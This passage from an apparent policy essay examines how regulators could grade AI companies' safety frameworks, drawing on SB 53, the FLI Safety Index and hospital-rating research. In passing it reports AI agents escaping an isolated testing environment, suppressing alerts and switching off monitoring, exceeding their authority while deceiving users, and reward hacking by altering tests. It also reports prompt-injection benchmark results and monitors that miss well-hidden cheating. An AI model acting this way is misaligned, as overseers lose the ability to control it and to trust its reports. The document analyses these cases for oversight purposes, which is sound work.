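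When scores are this close, a regulator could put companies into groups and leave out the exact order. In SaferAI's results, Anthropic and OpenAI are clearly ahead of everyone else, and Magic, Naver and Cohere are clearly behind. But a company just below the boundary of a group will have the same incentive as Dogwood.

### When there are only a dozen companies

In a field this small, one company can change the standard for all the others. If Anthropic abolished its executive post for AI safety, the highest current score on that criterion would fall from 75% to 25%, and safety staff at other companies would lose their best example. A regulator could prevent this by using the highest score any company has ever reached as the benchmark, and noting when that company has since dropped the practice.

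The small number of companies also makes detailed assessment easier. A small team at SaferAI read all twelve frameworks and wrote detailed findings for each company, whereas a regulator with thousands of factories to assess has to rely much more on simple scores.

### Whether to announce the criteria

Companies that learn the criteria only when the report appears cannot improve in time for it, and can fairly complain that nobody told them what the regulator wanted. Publishing the criteria in advance also lets people find mistakes in them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is. It is taking comments until 21 December and has advised people not to rely on the scale before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. A regulator that consults like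 this should expect companies to argue for criteria they already meet.

Assessors also have reason to keep some details secret, because companies that know exactly what will be checked may improve only those things. OSHA, for example, did not announce its threshold for press releases. A regulator can announce the subject of a model test and keep the questions secret. Gray Swan, an AI security company, describes the methods behind its public record of safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, but keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in models' training data. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks.

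This is harder with safety documents, because the checklist for a document is the test. The regulator could still publish the checklist but withhold which claims it will ask a company to prove. For example, it could announce that it will check whether companies run the tests they promise, but choose which ones to check only after the documents are final.

### When the best practice is not good enough

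Comparing companies only with each other can miss that all of them are doing too little. For example, none of the twelve frameworks contains a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, so every company scored zero on that criterion. A report that showed only comparisons would give no company a reason to change on this point.

Relative standards can also loosen over time. On the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale, a jailbreak gets no points for added capability if an attacker could do the same thing with other available tools. As those tools improve, a jailbreak's rating could fall even though it has become no less dangerous. Similarly, some AI companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without such safeguards. A report that judged companies only against each other would make that decision easier to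 defend.

A regulator can print an absolute standard beside the comparison. For each criterion, the report would show the company's score, the best score among its competitors, and what the regulator thinks an adequate company would do. On the criterion for outside evaluators, both scores would be zero, and the standard would be a firm promise not to interfere with them.

The difficulty is deciding what is adequate. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how much stronger they should become as models improve. A company can dispute an official's view of what is adequate more easily than it can dispute what a competitor has already done. SaferAI describes its own standard as aspirational, and some of what it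 borrowed from aviation and nuclear power may not suit AI. But without that standard, nobody could see how far the whole industry has to go. A company that reached the peer ceiling would lead SaferAI's table by 20 points but would still score only 54%.

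## When companies improve the document and not the practice

An assessor who scores a safety document reads what the company wrote, but safety depends on what the company does. Changing the document is usually easier than changing the practice. A writer can add a paragraph about biology tests in a few days, whereas running the tests may take weeks and delay a release.

### Four responses to a low score

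Suppose a company's framework says only that it tests its models for biological risks "regularly", and an assessor gives it 25% on that criterion. A year later the company promises in the framework to test before every release, and the score rises to 75%. The increase has four possible explanations.

| Response | What the company did | What its records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Began testing every model and wrote that down | More tests after the report than before it |
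| Honest documentation | Had tested every model for two years and now says so | The same tests before and after the report |
| Cosmetic rewriting | Wrote a testing schedule but tests as seldom as before | Releases with no test behind them |
| Shifted effort | Moved staff to biology tests from monitoring its own use of its models, which nobody scores | More biology tests, but fewer hours spent on monitoring |

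The score rises by 50 points in every case. Honest documentation has some value, because competitors can copy the practice and the company will find it harder to drop. But documentation does not make the current model safer, so a regulator should not count it as a safety improvement.

An assessor needs records from before the first report to distinguish honest documentation from real improvement, and information about something the report does not score to detect shifted effort. A regulator should collect both in the first year, because a company may be unable or unwilling to reconstruct them later.

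### Gaming in hospitals and restaurants

Surgeons can lower their published death rates by operating on healthier patients. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this by comparing records of elderly heart patients from 1987 to 1994 in New York and Pennsylvania, which had begun publishing death rates after bypass surgery, with records from states that had not. After publication, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere. Their hospital costs in the year before admission, a rough measure of how ill they were, fell by about 4% to 5%. Both states adjusted death rates for patients' illnesses, but a surgeon can notice signs of frailty that a formula leaves out.

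The researchers also followed elderly people who had heart attacks, whether or not they had surgery, so surgeons could not improve these results by selecting patients. Publication helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall, treatment cost more and patients did worse, especially the sickest. The study covers only the first few years of publication, and its results may not hold for later years.

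AI companies could avoid difficult cases too. If finding a dangerous capability triggers expensive safeguards, and assessors check those safeguards, a company has a reason not to test very hard for the capability.

The evidence from restaurants is more disputed. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades that restaurants displayed in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. The fall in admissions was the more persuasive result, because neither restaurants nor inspectors could alter the hospital figures.

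*Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) analysed more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and reached much less positive conclusions about grading. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant received an A. In New York City, a good score barely predicted how clean a restaurant would be at later inspections, and Ho found no clear fall in illness after the city introduced grades in 2010. The city also diverted inspectors from more serious hazards to settle disputes over grades. Much of the fault lay with officials, who gave out grades that meant little. An assessor who deals with the same dozen AI companies every year, and hears their complaints, could also become more generous over time.

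Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader later re-examined the Los Angeles grades in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began, so illness there was likely to fall anyway. The same method showed a similar "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Although nobody could manipulate the illness figures, the comparison was wrong, so the 20% fall is poor evidence that restaurants became cleaner.

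A hospital rating scheme in England produced both improvement and manipulation. From 2001 to 2005 the government gave hospitals zero to three stars, largely for meeting targets such as short waiting times, and chief executives of zero-star hospitals risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Some hospitals achieved this partly by leaving patients in ambulances outside until staff were ready to see them. Auditors who visited 41 hospital organisations found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three and reporting errors at 19.

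A fall from 23% to 5.3% is probably too large for such tricks to explain entirely. But Bevan and Hood could not say how much of it was real, because nobody had systematically audited the figures. A regulator that catches a few AI companies gaming its report should not conclude that the report has failed, but it should check a sample of the others before claiming success.

### Why a law can reward vague promises

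California's SB 53 makes large AI developers follow the safety frameworks they publish, which should bring their conduct closer to their documents. But each company writes its own framework. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If a company promises two weeks of tests before each release, it breaks the law by stopping after ten days, but a violation is much harder to prove if the company promised only "appropriate" tests.

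*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, goes further. It argues that a company could lawfully write that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks, and that it can drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of its policy. California may still limit the vagueness. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists the frameworks' level of detail among the choices the state makes as it puts the law into practice.

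A comparative report can offset the incentive to make vague promises by giving specific ones higher scores. In an example with invented numbers, a company caught breaking a specific promise loses $3 million, from a $1 million fine (the maximum for one violation under SB 53) and $2 million in damage to its reputation. Making the promise raises its score by three points, each worth $500,000 if customers notice. With a 50% chance that they notice, the expected gain from the promise is $750,000.

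A reliable company has a 5% chance of breaking the promise and an expected loss of $150,000, so it makes the promise. An unreliable company has a 30% chance and an expected loss of $900,000, so it stays vague. The law and the grade therefore work better together than separately. Neither company would gain anything by being specific without the grade, and if there were no penalty for breaking promises, both would be specific and readers could not tell which to believe.

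This result depends on outsiders noticing when a company breaks its promise. If they discover only half the breaches, the unreliable company's expected loss falls to $450,000, so it will make a promise it may well break. SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

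A promise can also be specific but weak. Naver scored 90% in SaferAI's assessment for stating how often it would test its models, but only 10% overall. A regulator should score how precise a promise is separately from how much protection it offers.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what one of OpenAI's promises meant. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company had treated as "High" in cybersecurity, meaning roughly that it could remove obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks.

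OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out in a table what follows from that rating. One column lists the required safeguards, including safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment", and mentions no further condition. According to the column beside it, which describes the risks, a model able to get around OpenAI's monitoring could undermine the company's control of all other risks "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

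The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally. On that reading, OpenAI needed the misalignment safeguards because GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, and the group said the company did not appear to have put them in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that Johnston called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

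OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says the company had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model had not shown such autonomy in the company's tests, that internal experts agreed, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

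The text supports the Midas Project's reading, because the safeguards column states the requirement without a condition. OpenAI's reading is not absurd, though, since the safeguards are meant to prevent the risk described beside them, and that risk depends on autonomy. Before anyone had a stake in the answer, the rating project AI Lab Watch concluded in an April 2025 post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that a High rating in cybersecurity would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards.

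Apart from the wording, OpenAI's position has another weakness. The company treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability. But on autonomy, it treated the model as lacking the ability, even though it admitted that it had no robust test and relied on substitutes. The evidence in the system card is mixed. American government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, but it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one of the security company Irregular's tests.

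OpenAI also acknowledges in the system card that it checked its internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI seems not to have complied. The attorney general's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating.

The dispute shows why companies have an incentive to be vague. OpenAI could be accused because it had named a particular safeguard, rated its model cautiously and disclosed the limits of its monitoring. A company that did none of this would have been harder to accuse. A comparative report could have helped OpenAI as well as the public. An assessor reading the framework in spring 2025 could have asked which meaning the company intended, almost ten months before the answer could affect a release.

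A similar dispute followed in September. In May, OpenAI had published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements. In it, the company committed to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini report that the system cards for its next three major releases, up to GPT-6 Astra, contained no tiers, and that the Midas Project now alleged at least three violations. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and said the older framework was still the basis of its work on severe risks.

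An assessor who read only the May document might have praised OpenAI for its clear tiers. Comparing the document with the system cards takes an afternoon and shows that the tier assignments are missing from the cards. Only people or records inside the company could show whether OpenAI never assigned the tiers or assigned them and did not publish them.

### Checking what companies do

Interviewing staff is the quickest way to find out whether a company's practice matches its document. An assessor can ask the engineers who run a test when they last ran it, how long they had, and what happened when a model did badly. The answers are most useful when the assessor chooses whom to interview and speaks to them without a manager present. Even then, a company can prepare its employees for the interviews, and they may fear for their jobs, particularly since OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers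 in October.

SB 53 protects only some whistleblowers. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a whistleblower may go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and must have reasonable cause to believe that there is a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. An engineer who tells a visiting assessor that a test was rushed may not meet that standard. A regulator that relies on interviews should therefore make sure that the law protects people who answer its questions.

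Internal records are harder to dispute than memories. A regulator does not need to check every promise, provided that it picks a sample at random. Suppose a company has made 40 promises that an assessor can check and has broken eight. If the assessor asks for the records behind ten of them, the chance that all ten turn out to be promises the company kept is:

(32/40) × (31/39) × … × (23/31) ≈ 8%

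The assessor therefore has a 92% chance of finding at least one breach. If the company has broken only one promise, the chance falls to 25%, so sampling is good at exposing widespread neglect but likely to miss a single serious lapse. Sampling also works only if the records are genuine, which is easier to judge when they are dated automatically, as test logs usually are.

OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, a lapse that records might have revealed in advance. In a multistate letter to the company, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated testing environment was isolated. A company can promise isolation in its framework, but an assessor would need the results of a security check to know whether anyone had tested it.

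A regulator without legal powers may not get such records. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and his office said in November that the company had still not answered its detailed questions about such attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A non-binding report can at least publish each refusal beside the competitors' answers.

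Incident data come closer to what the public cares about because they record things that went wrong, but they cover only what somebody noticed and was willing to share. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an AI agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. METR found none in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence. But OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

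Ranking companies by their number of incidents would reward those that look least carefully. A company with good monitoring may find 30 minor problems while a careless competitor finds two. A fairer ranking would score how quickly a company detected each incident, who detected it, and what the company changed afterwards. OpenAI would have done badly on this measure in July. California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company missed or ignored earlier signs of escape and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

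### Testing the models themselves

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, measures what models do when they work as agents. One of its 17 benchmarks covers reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to score well without properly completing its task. For example, an agent told to fix a program might alter the test that checks the program.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the results across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated at a rate of 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. No assessor could have learned this from the companies' frameworks. A customer choosing an agent to work unsupervised would have good reason to care about a difference between 1% and 50%.

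The ranking changes depending on which danger is tested. In another benchmark, Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that the models had to process. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. An Nvidia model had the worst result, 94.3%, although Nvidia had helped develop 12 of the benchmarks. A company that trained its models only to avoid cheating could rise in one table while its models remained easy to manipulate, which would be another form of shifted effort.

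Measurements of cheating also depend on how well the tester detects it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search for cheating in records of its own tests, and treats the rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. NIST, the American standards agency, likewise cautions that its figures show what its review tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. A model that hides its cheating well could therefore look more honest than one that cheats clumsily. Small differences between rates, such as 0.8% and 4.1%, are less reliable than large ones, and a regulator should not compare rates from testers that use different methods.

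A more basic limit is that the tracker tests models, not companies. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result for cheating two weeks after California sued its developer, OpenAI, over the July attack on Hugging Face. These facts are compatible because the agents in that attack ran on experimental models inside OpenAI. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with such models. Tests of a released product cannot show how the company guarded earlier versions. To find that out, a regulator would have to ask the staff who ran those experiments and see their records.

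## What published grades have done to AI companies so far

Non-profit groups and academics have done nearly all the grading of AI companies, so their grades are only indirect evidence of how a regulator's report would affect companies. But these groups have graded some companies several times, so an observer can look at what changed after each criticism and consider what else might have caused the change.

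### The British request of October 2023

The British government came close to producing a comparative report shortly before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. According to the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), it asked several leading AI companies to describe their policies in nine areas, such as how they would manage risk as their models improved. On 27 October the companies published their answers, and the government published a list of 42 good practices in the same areas but did not score the answers.

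A group of 15 researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, graded AI companies on their practices, and the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published the results. The researchers gave a company two points for each practice it clearly met, one for each it might have met and none for each it had not. Anthropic scored 82% of the available points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

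Several companies lost points for lacking what is now called a frontier safety framework. Only Anthropic had published one. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy. Google DeepMind and OpenAI published their frameworks within months, but the scores probably had little influence, because both companies had announced the work before they were scored. Anthropic (2026) says its own example encouraged them. The government's request and the summit may also have sped up the work.

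The request itself is better evidence of what a regulator could achieve. Six companies answered publicly on the same day, although the government had no power to make them. The answers varied a good deal in quality. Amazon's was short, and Anthropic seems to have read a question about all its training data as one about its users' data, and lost points as a result. An assessor could have cleared this up by speaking to Anthropic before scoring. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took as a sign that the government had worded the practice too vaguely.

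### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The longest-running set of grades is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The institute's staff collect evidence about each company, and a panel of outside experts grades the company in six areas, from risk assessment to "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The overall score is the average of the six grades, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

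The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covered six companies. The institute added DeepSeek in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), Alibaba Cloud in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), and Mistral in July 2026.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Graders | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Companies that answered the survey | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |
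| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
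| DeepSeek | | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | | | | F (0.33) |

No company has scored above a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's assessments. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first again, Meta rose to fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. One sentence in that edition lists OpenAI's grade as a C+, but the edition's scorecard and the institute's website both list it as a C.

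The letter grades make some changes in score look larger than they are and don't show others. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C after losing only 0.03 points, because the boundary is at 2.3. Alibaba Cloud lost 0.11 points and kept its D-.

For the six companies in every edition of the index, the average score rose from 1.25 in December 2024 to 1.57 in July 2025 and 1.74 in December 2025, then fell to 1.63. The largest rise came between the first two editions, when the institute also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and brought in SaferAI's analysis of the companies' safety frameworks. These were its largest changes to the method, so the higher scores may not mean that the index changed the companies' behaviour.

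Later changes also affected the comparison. In July 2025 a company's lobbying on AI safety laws counted towards its governance grade. By December it counted towards information sharing instead, so a company that lobbied against regulation could get a better governance grade without changing its behaviour. Each grader decides how much weight to give each indicator, and only four people have served on all four panels.

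The last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index are the easiest to compare, because the second kept all 35 indicators from the first and added only two, on serious incidents and military use. Of the eight companies in both editions, seven scored lower in July 2026, and only Meta scored higher. The new indicators and changes to the panel may explain part of the decline.

DeepSeek's scores suggest how much a score can move for reasons other than a company's safety work. Its score rose by 0.65 points in the second half of 2025 and fell by 0.55 in the first half of 2026, though the company neither published a framework nor answered the survey at any point. In December 2025 reviewers gave Chinese companies some credit for practices that Chinese law required, and the institute noted that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about risk. Those are reasonable things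 to reward, but they don't show that DeepSeek's safety work improved greatly and then got much worse. Meta's rise of 0.22 points is well within this range, so the score alone is weak evidence that Meta became safer. Looking at what the companies changed is more useful.

### Answers to the survey

The index's clearest effect is that more companies answer the institute's survey. In December 2024 only xAI and Zhipu AI did. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. OpenAI answered in July 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that December, and Meta in 2026. This change is easier to attribute to the index than others are, because no law requires companies to answer a non-profit's survey and no scandal concerned this one.

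Companies had reasons besides the grade to answer the survey. The second survey had 34 questions, down from 85 in the first, so it was much easier to answer. In the first edition, the Future of Life Institute lowered a company's transparency mark by one grade step if it did not take part, but this took only about 0.05 points off the overall score. Executives may have cared more about the row in the published scorecard that showed who had answered.

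The institute has slightly overstated the progress. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had participated "for the first time". Five was a new total, but OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI had already answered in July. In 2026 Meta joined and xAI dropped out, so the total stayed at five while the number of companies assessed rose to nine.

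In one informative answer, OpenAI revealed that outside testers had finished their work only after the company had been using the model widely internally for some time. No other company explained how its external tests related to internal use. The panel criticised the whole industry for neglecting the period of internal use, and the institute told OpenAI to assess the risks before that use begins. Answering honestly therefore exposed a company to specific criticism that it could have avoided by leaving the question blank. A regulator could reduce this advantage by giving any company that refuses to answer the lowest mark on that criterion.

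### Published whistleblowing policies

In July 2025 OpenAI was the only graded company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute attributes the publication to a scandal in which journalists revealed that OpenAI had restricted what departing employees could say about the company. The institute then told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full policies too.

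A year later, in July 2026, Anthropic was the only one of the four companies that had published a version of its policy. It had given the institute more details in the December 2025 survey and promised to publish one soon. Google DeepMind and Meta gave the institute some information about their policies but did not publish them in full.

Anthropic's publication is probably the best evidence that the index changed a company's conduct. The institute asked for a specific document and named a competitor that had already published one, and Anthropic published its own within a year. California's SB 53 is another possible explanation, because it requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers. But the law also covers Google DeepMind and Meta, so it does not explain why only Anthropic published. Anthropic may have planned to publish anyway, since it has a reputation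 for openness and the document was easy to publish.

Publishing a policy does not ensure that a company treats whistleblowers well. In July 2026 the graders judged that OpenAI's record did not match its policy, and three months later the company dismissed the three safety researchers. Even the best policies scored close to zero on investigating complaints and checking that the system works. Meta had a reasonably good policy but was enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising the company.

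### Meta's new framework

Meta received an F in the first edition, partly because it had not yet published the safety framework it had promised at the Seoul summit. It published its first framework in February 2025, two months after the grade. That was the deadline companies had accepted in Seoul, so Meta would probably have published it without the F.

In April 2026 Meta replaced this document with a much fuller one, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. It covers the risk of losing control of a model, commits Meta to publishing a report with each major release, and makes the Chief AI Officer responsible for approving releases. The Future of Life Institute had asked for several of these changes four months earlier, including clearer authority over releases and more informative reports on models. Meta's grade for its safety framework then rose from D+ to C-.

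The law is a stronger explanation. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how a company decides whether to release a model, and the institute itself observes that five companies expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. In its text, Meta also promises employees a way to report "any specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", which closely follows the wording of SB 53. Reviewers noticed that Meta had begun to take extreme risks more seriously after a change of leadership, so some of the improvement may reflect the views of new executives.

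Meta's answer to the survey is therefore the only part of its rise that the index clearly caused. The new framework is also not better in every way. In December 2025 the institute praised Meta for clear thresholds, but in July 2026 a reviewer complained that the new framework left thresholds undisclosed and covered a narrower range of risks.

### Good practices that companies dropped

Praise has not kept good practices in place. In July 2025 the graders commended Anthropic as the only company to run a trial with human participants testing whether its flagship model would help someone carry out a biological attack. They also praised it for not training on users' data. By December Anthropic had left such a trial out of its latest round of assessments and had begun to train on users' conversations by default. By July 2026 none of the nine companies had run such a trial on the flagship model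 the institute examined.

A trial with people is slow and expensive. Anthropic says it supported a long laboratory study of biological risk, but that the results were ambiguous and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. These obstacles also fit the decision rule set out earlier, since answering a survey or publishing an existing policy costs little, whereas a trial that delays a release can cost far more than a slightly better grade is worth.

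### Weaker promises to pause

The most expensive promise an AI company can make is to stop developing a model. In the July 2026 edition, the graders found that the four highest-scoring companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or abandoned such promises.

Anthropic's change is the best documented. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original 2023 policy set capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest measures are now in the second group. Anthropic also publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared",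 and it promises to grade itself on them.

Anthropic gives three main reasons:

- It often cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either.
- Governments have acted more slowly than it expected, and American politics has turned against regulation.
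- One company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Competition is behind all three. Anthropic argues in its new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

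Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let the company adjust its safeguards in response to the risk from other companies' models, provided that it says so publicly, does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than theirs. The graders say that Google DeepMind effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta also retreated.

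The argument about competition has some force. If Anthropic alone stopped for a year, the world would still get the dangerous models, and Anthropic would have less influence over how companies made them safe. But a pledge that depends on competitors does little if every company makes the same kind of pledge, since each can then use the others as a reason not to stop. The graders warned of a collective race to the bottom. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if their main competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

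The penalties for broken promises in California's SB 53 may have encouraged the changes in 2026, although Anthropic does not list them among its reasons. The penalties cannot explain OpenAI's change, which came months before the state passed the law.

The index did not prevent any of this, and its grades barely reflected it. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, while its overall score fell by 0.01. The new policy has more detail, regular risk reports and a yearly outside check on whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, and the graders evidently thought that these outweighed the lost promise. They may have been right about the document as a whole, but an executive who looked only at the grades would conclude that a company can drop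 its most demanding commitment and still earn a higher grade by improving the rest. A regulator could avoid this by listing, next to each company's grade, every commitment the company has weakened since the last report.

### Whether improvements last

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 for what they publish about their models, including the training data, the computing power used and the effects on users. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025.

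The index probably caused part of the early rise. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked each company to report on all 100 indicators, and this request, much like the British government's, prompted the companies to release information they had never published before.

The later fall is harder to interpret because the researchers revised the indicators for the 2025 edition and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The average would probably have changed even if every company had published as much as before, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became as secretive as they had been in 2023. Still, a rise between two editions is poor evidence of a lasting change. A company that describes one model in detail has to do the same work for the next, and it may not bother if nobody important noticed the first time.

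Some assessments also stop being updated. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had worked on the Cambridge scores in 2023, ran two rating sites, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims. According to the Future of Life Institute, AI Lab Watch was last updated on 15 September 2025 and AI Safety Claims two weeks earlier. The institute had used AI Lab Watch to track companies' safety research, so its own staff had to add the newer papers for the July 2026 edition.

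A company that fixed a weakness in October 2025 could not earn a better score from AI Lab Watch. A public body with a permanent budget could more credibly promise a report every year than a site that depends on one person, although a new government could still cancel it.

### How to measure the effect of a grade

None of this evidence shows what the companies would have done without the grades, because new laws took effect, competitors changed their policies and journalists exposed scandals during the same period. Johnson's method of comparing workplaces just above and just below a threshold would not work here, because only nine companies have grades.

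A regulator could get around the small number of companies by assigning individual criteria at random, instead of whole companies. Suppose it assesses twelve developers and finds 30 criteria on which each one does badly. It grades all of them, but for the first year it publishes no overall grade. For each company, it then divides the 30 criteria at random into three groups:

1. It publishes the company's grade on ten criteria, with the reasons.
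2. It sends the company its grades and the reasons on another ten, but does not publish them.
3. It keeps the grades on the last ten to itself.

These are the three conditions of the Wisconsin hospital experiment, applied to criteria. A year later, new assessors check all 360 weaknesses without knowing which grades were public. They use test records and interviews as well as documents.

Suppose each group contains 120 weaknesses, and the companies have fixed 48 of those with published grades (40%), 30 of those with private grades (25%) and 24 of those they heard nothing about (20%). The 20% reflects laws, scandals and the companies' own plans, which affect all three groups about equally. Telling a company about a weakness adds five percentage points, and publishing the grade adds another 15. If each repair is a separate decision, the margin of error on the 15 points is about 12 either way,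 so the regulator could be fairly confident that publicity had helped but would not know by how much. The five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The design could overestimate the effect of publicity if a company fixes a published weakness by taking staff away from an unpublished one. The regulator could check for this by comparing the total number of repairs with the number in an earlier year when it published nothing. The design could also underestimate the effect if companies learn from grades published about their competitors and fix the same weakness themselves.

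The regulator would also have to leave out the most serious weaknesses. If assessors found that an outsider could steal a model's weights, they should tell the company at once and not publish the details. The experiment would therefore measure how grades affect ordinary weaknesses, which are probably cheaper to fix than the dangers that worry people most.

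## When official criticism is mistaken or unfair

A bad grade is meant to damage a company's reputation, so a mistaken one does undeserved harm. The legal scholar Ernest Gellhorn examined this problem in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (1973), after interviewing American officials and the companies they had criticised. An agency normally had to give a company notice and a hearing before issuing a formal order against it, but it could issue a damaging press release without either.

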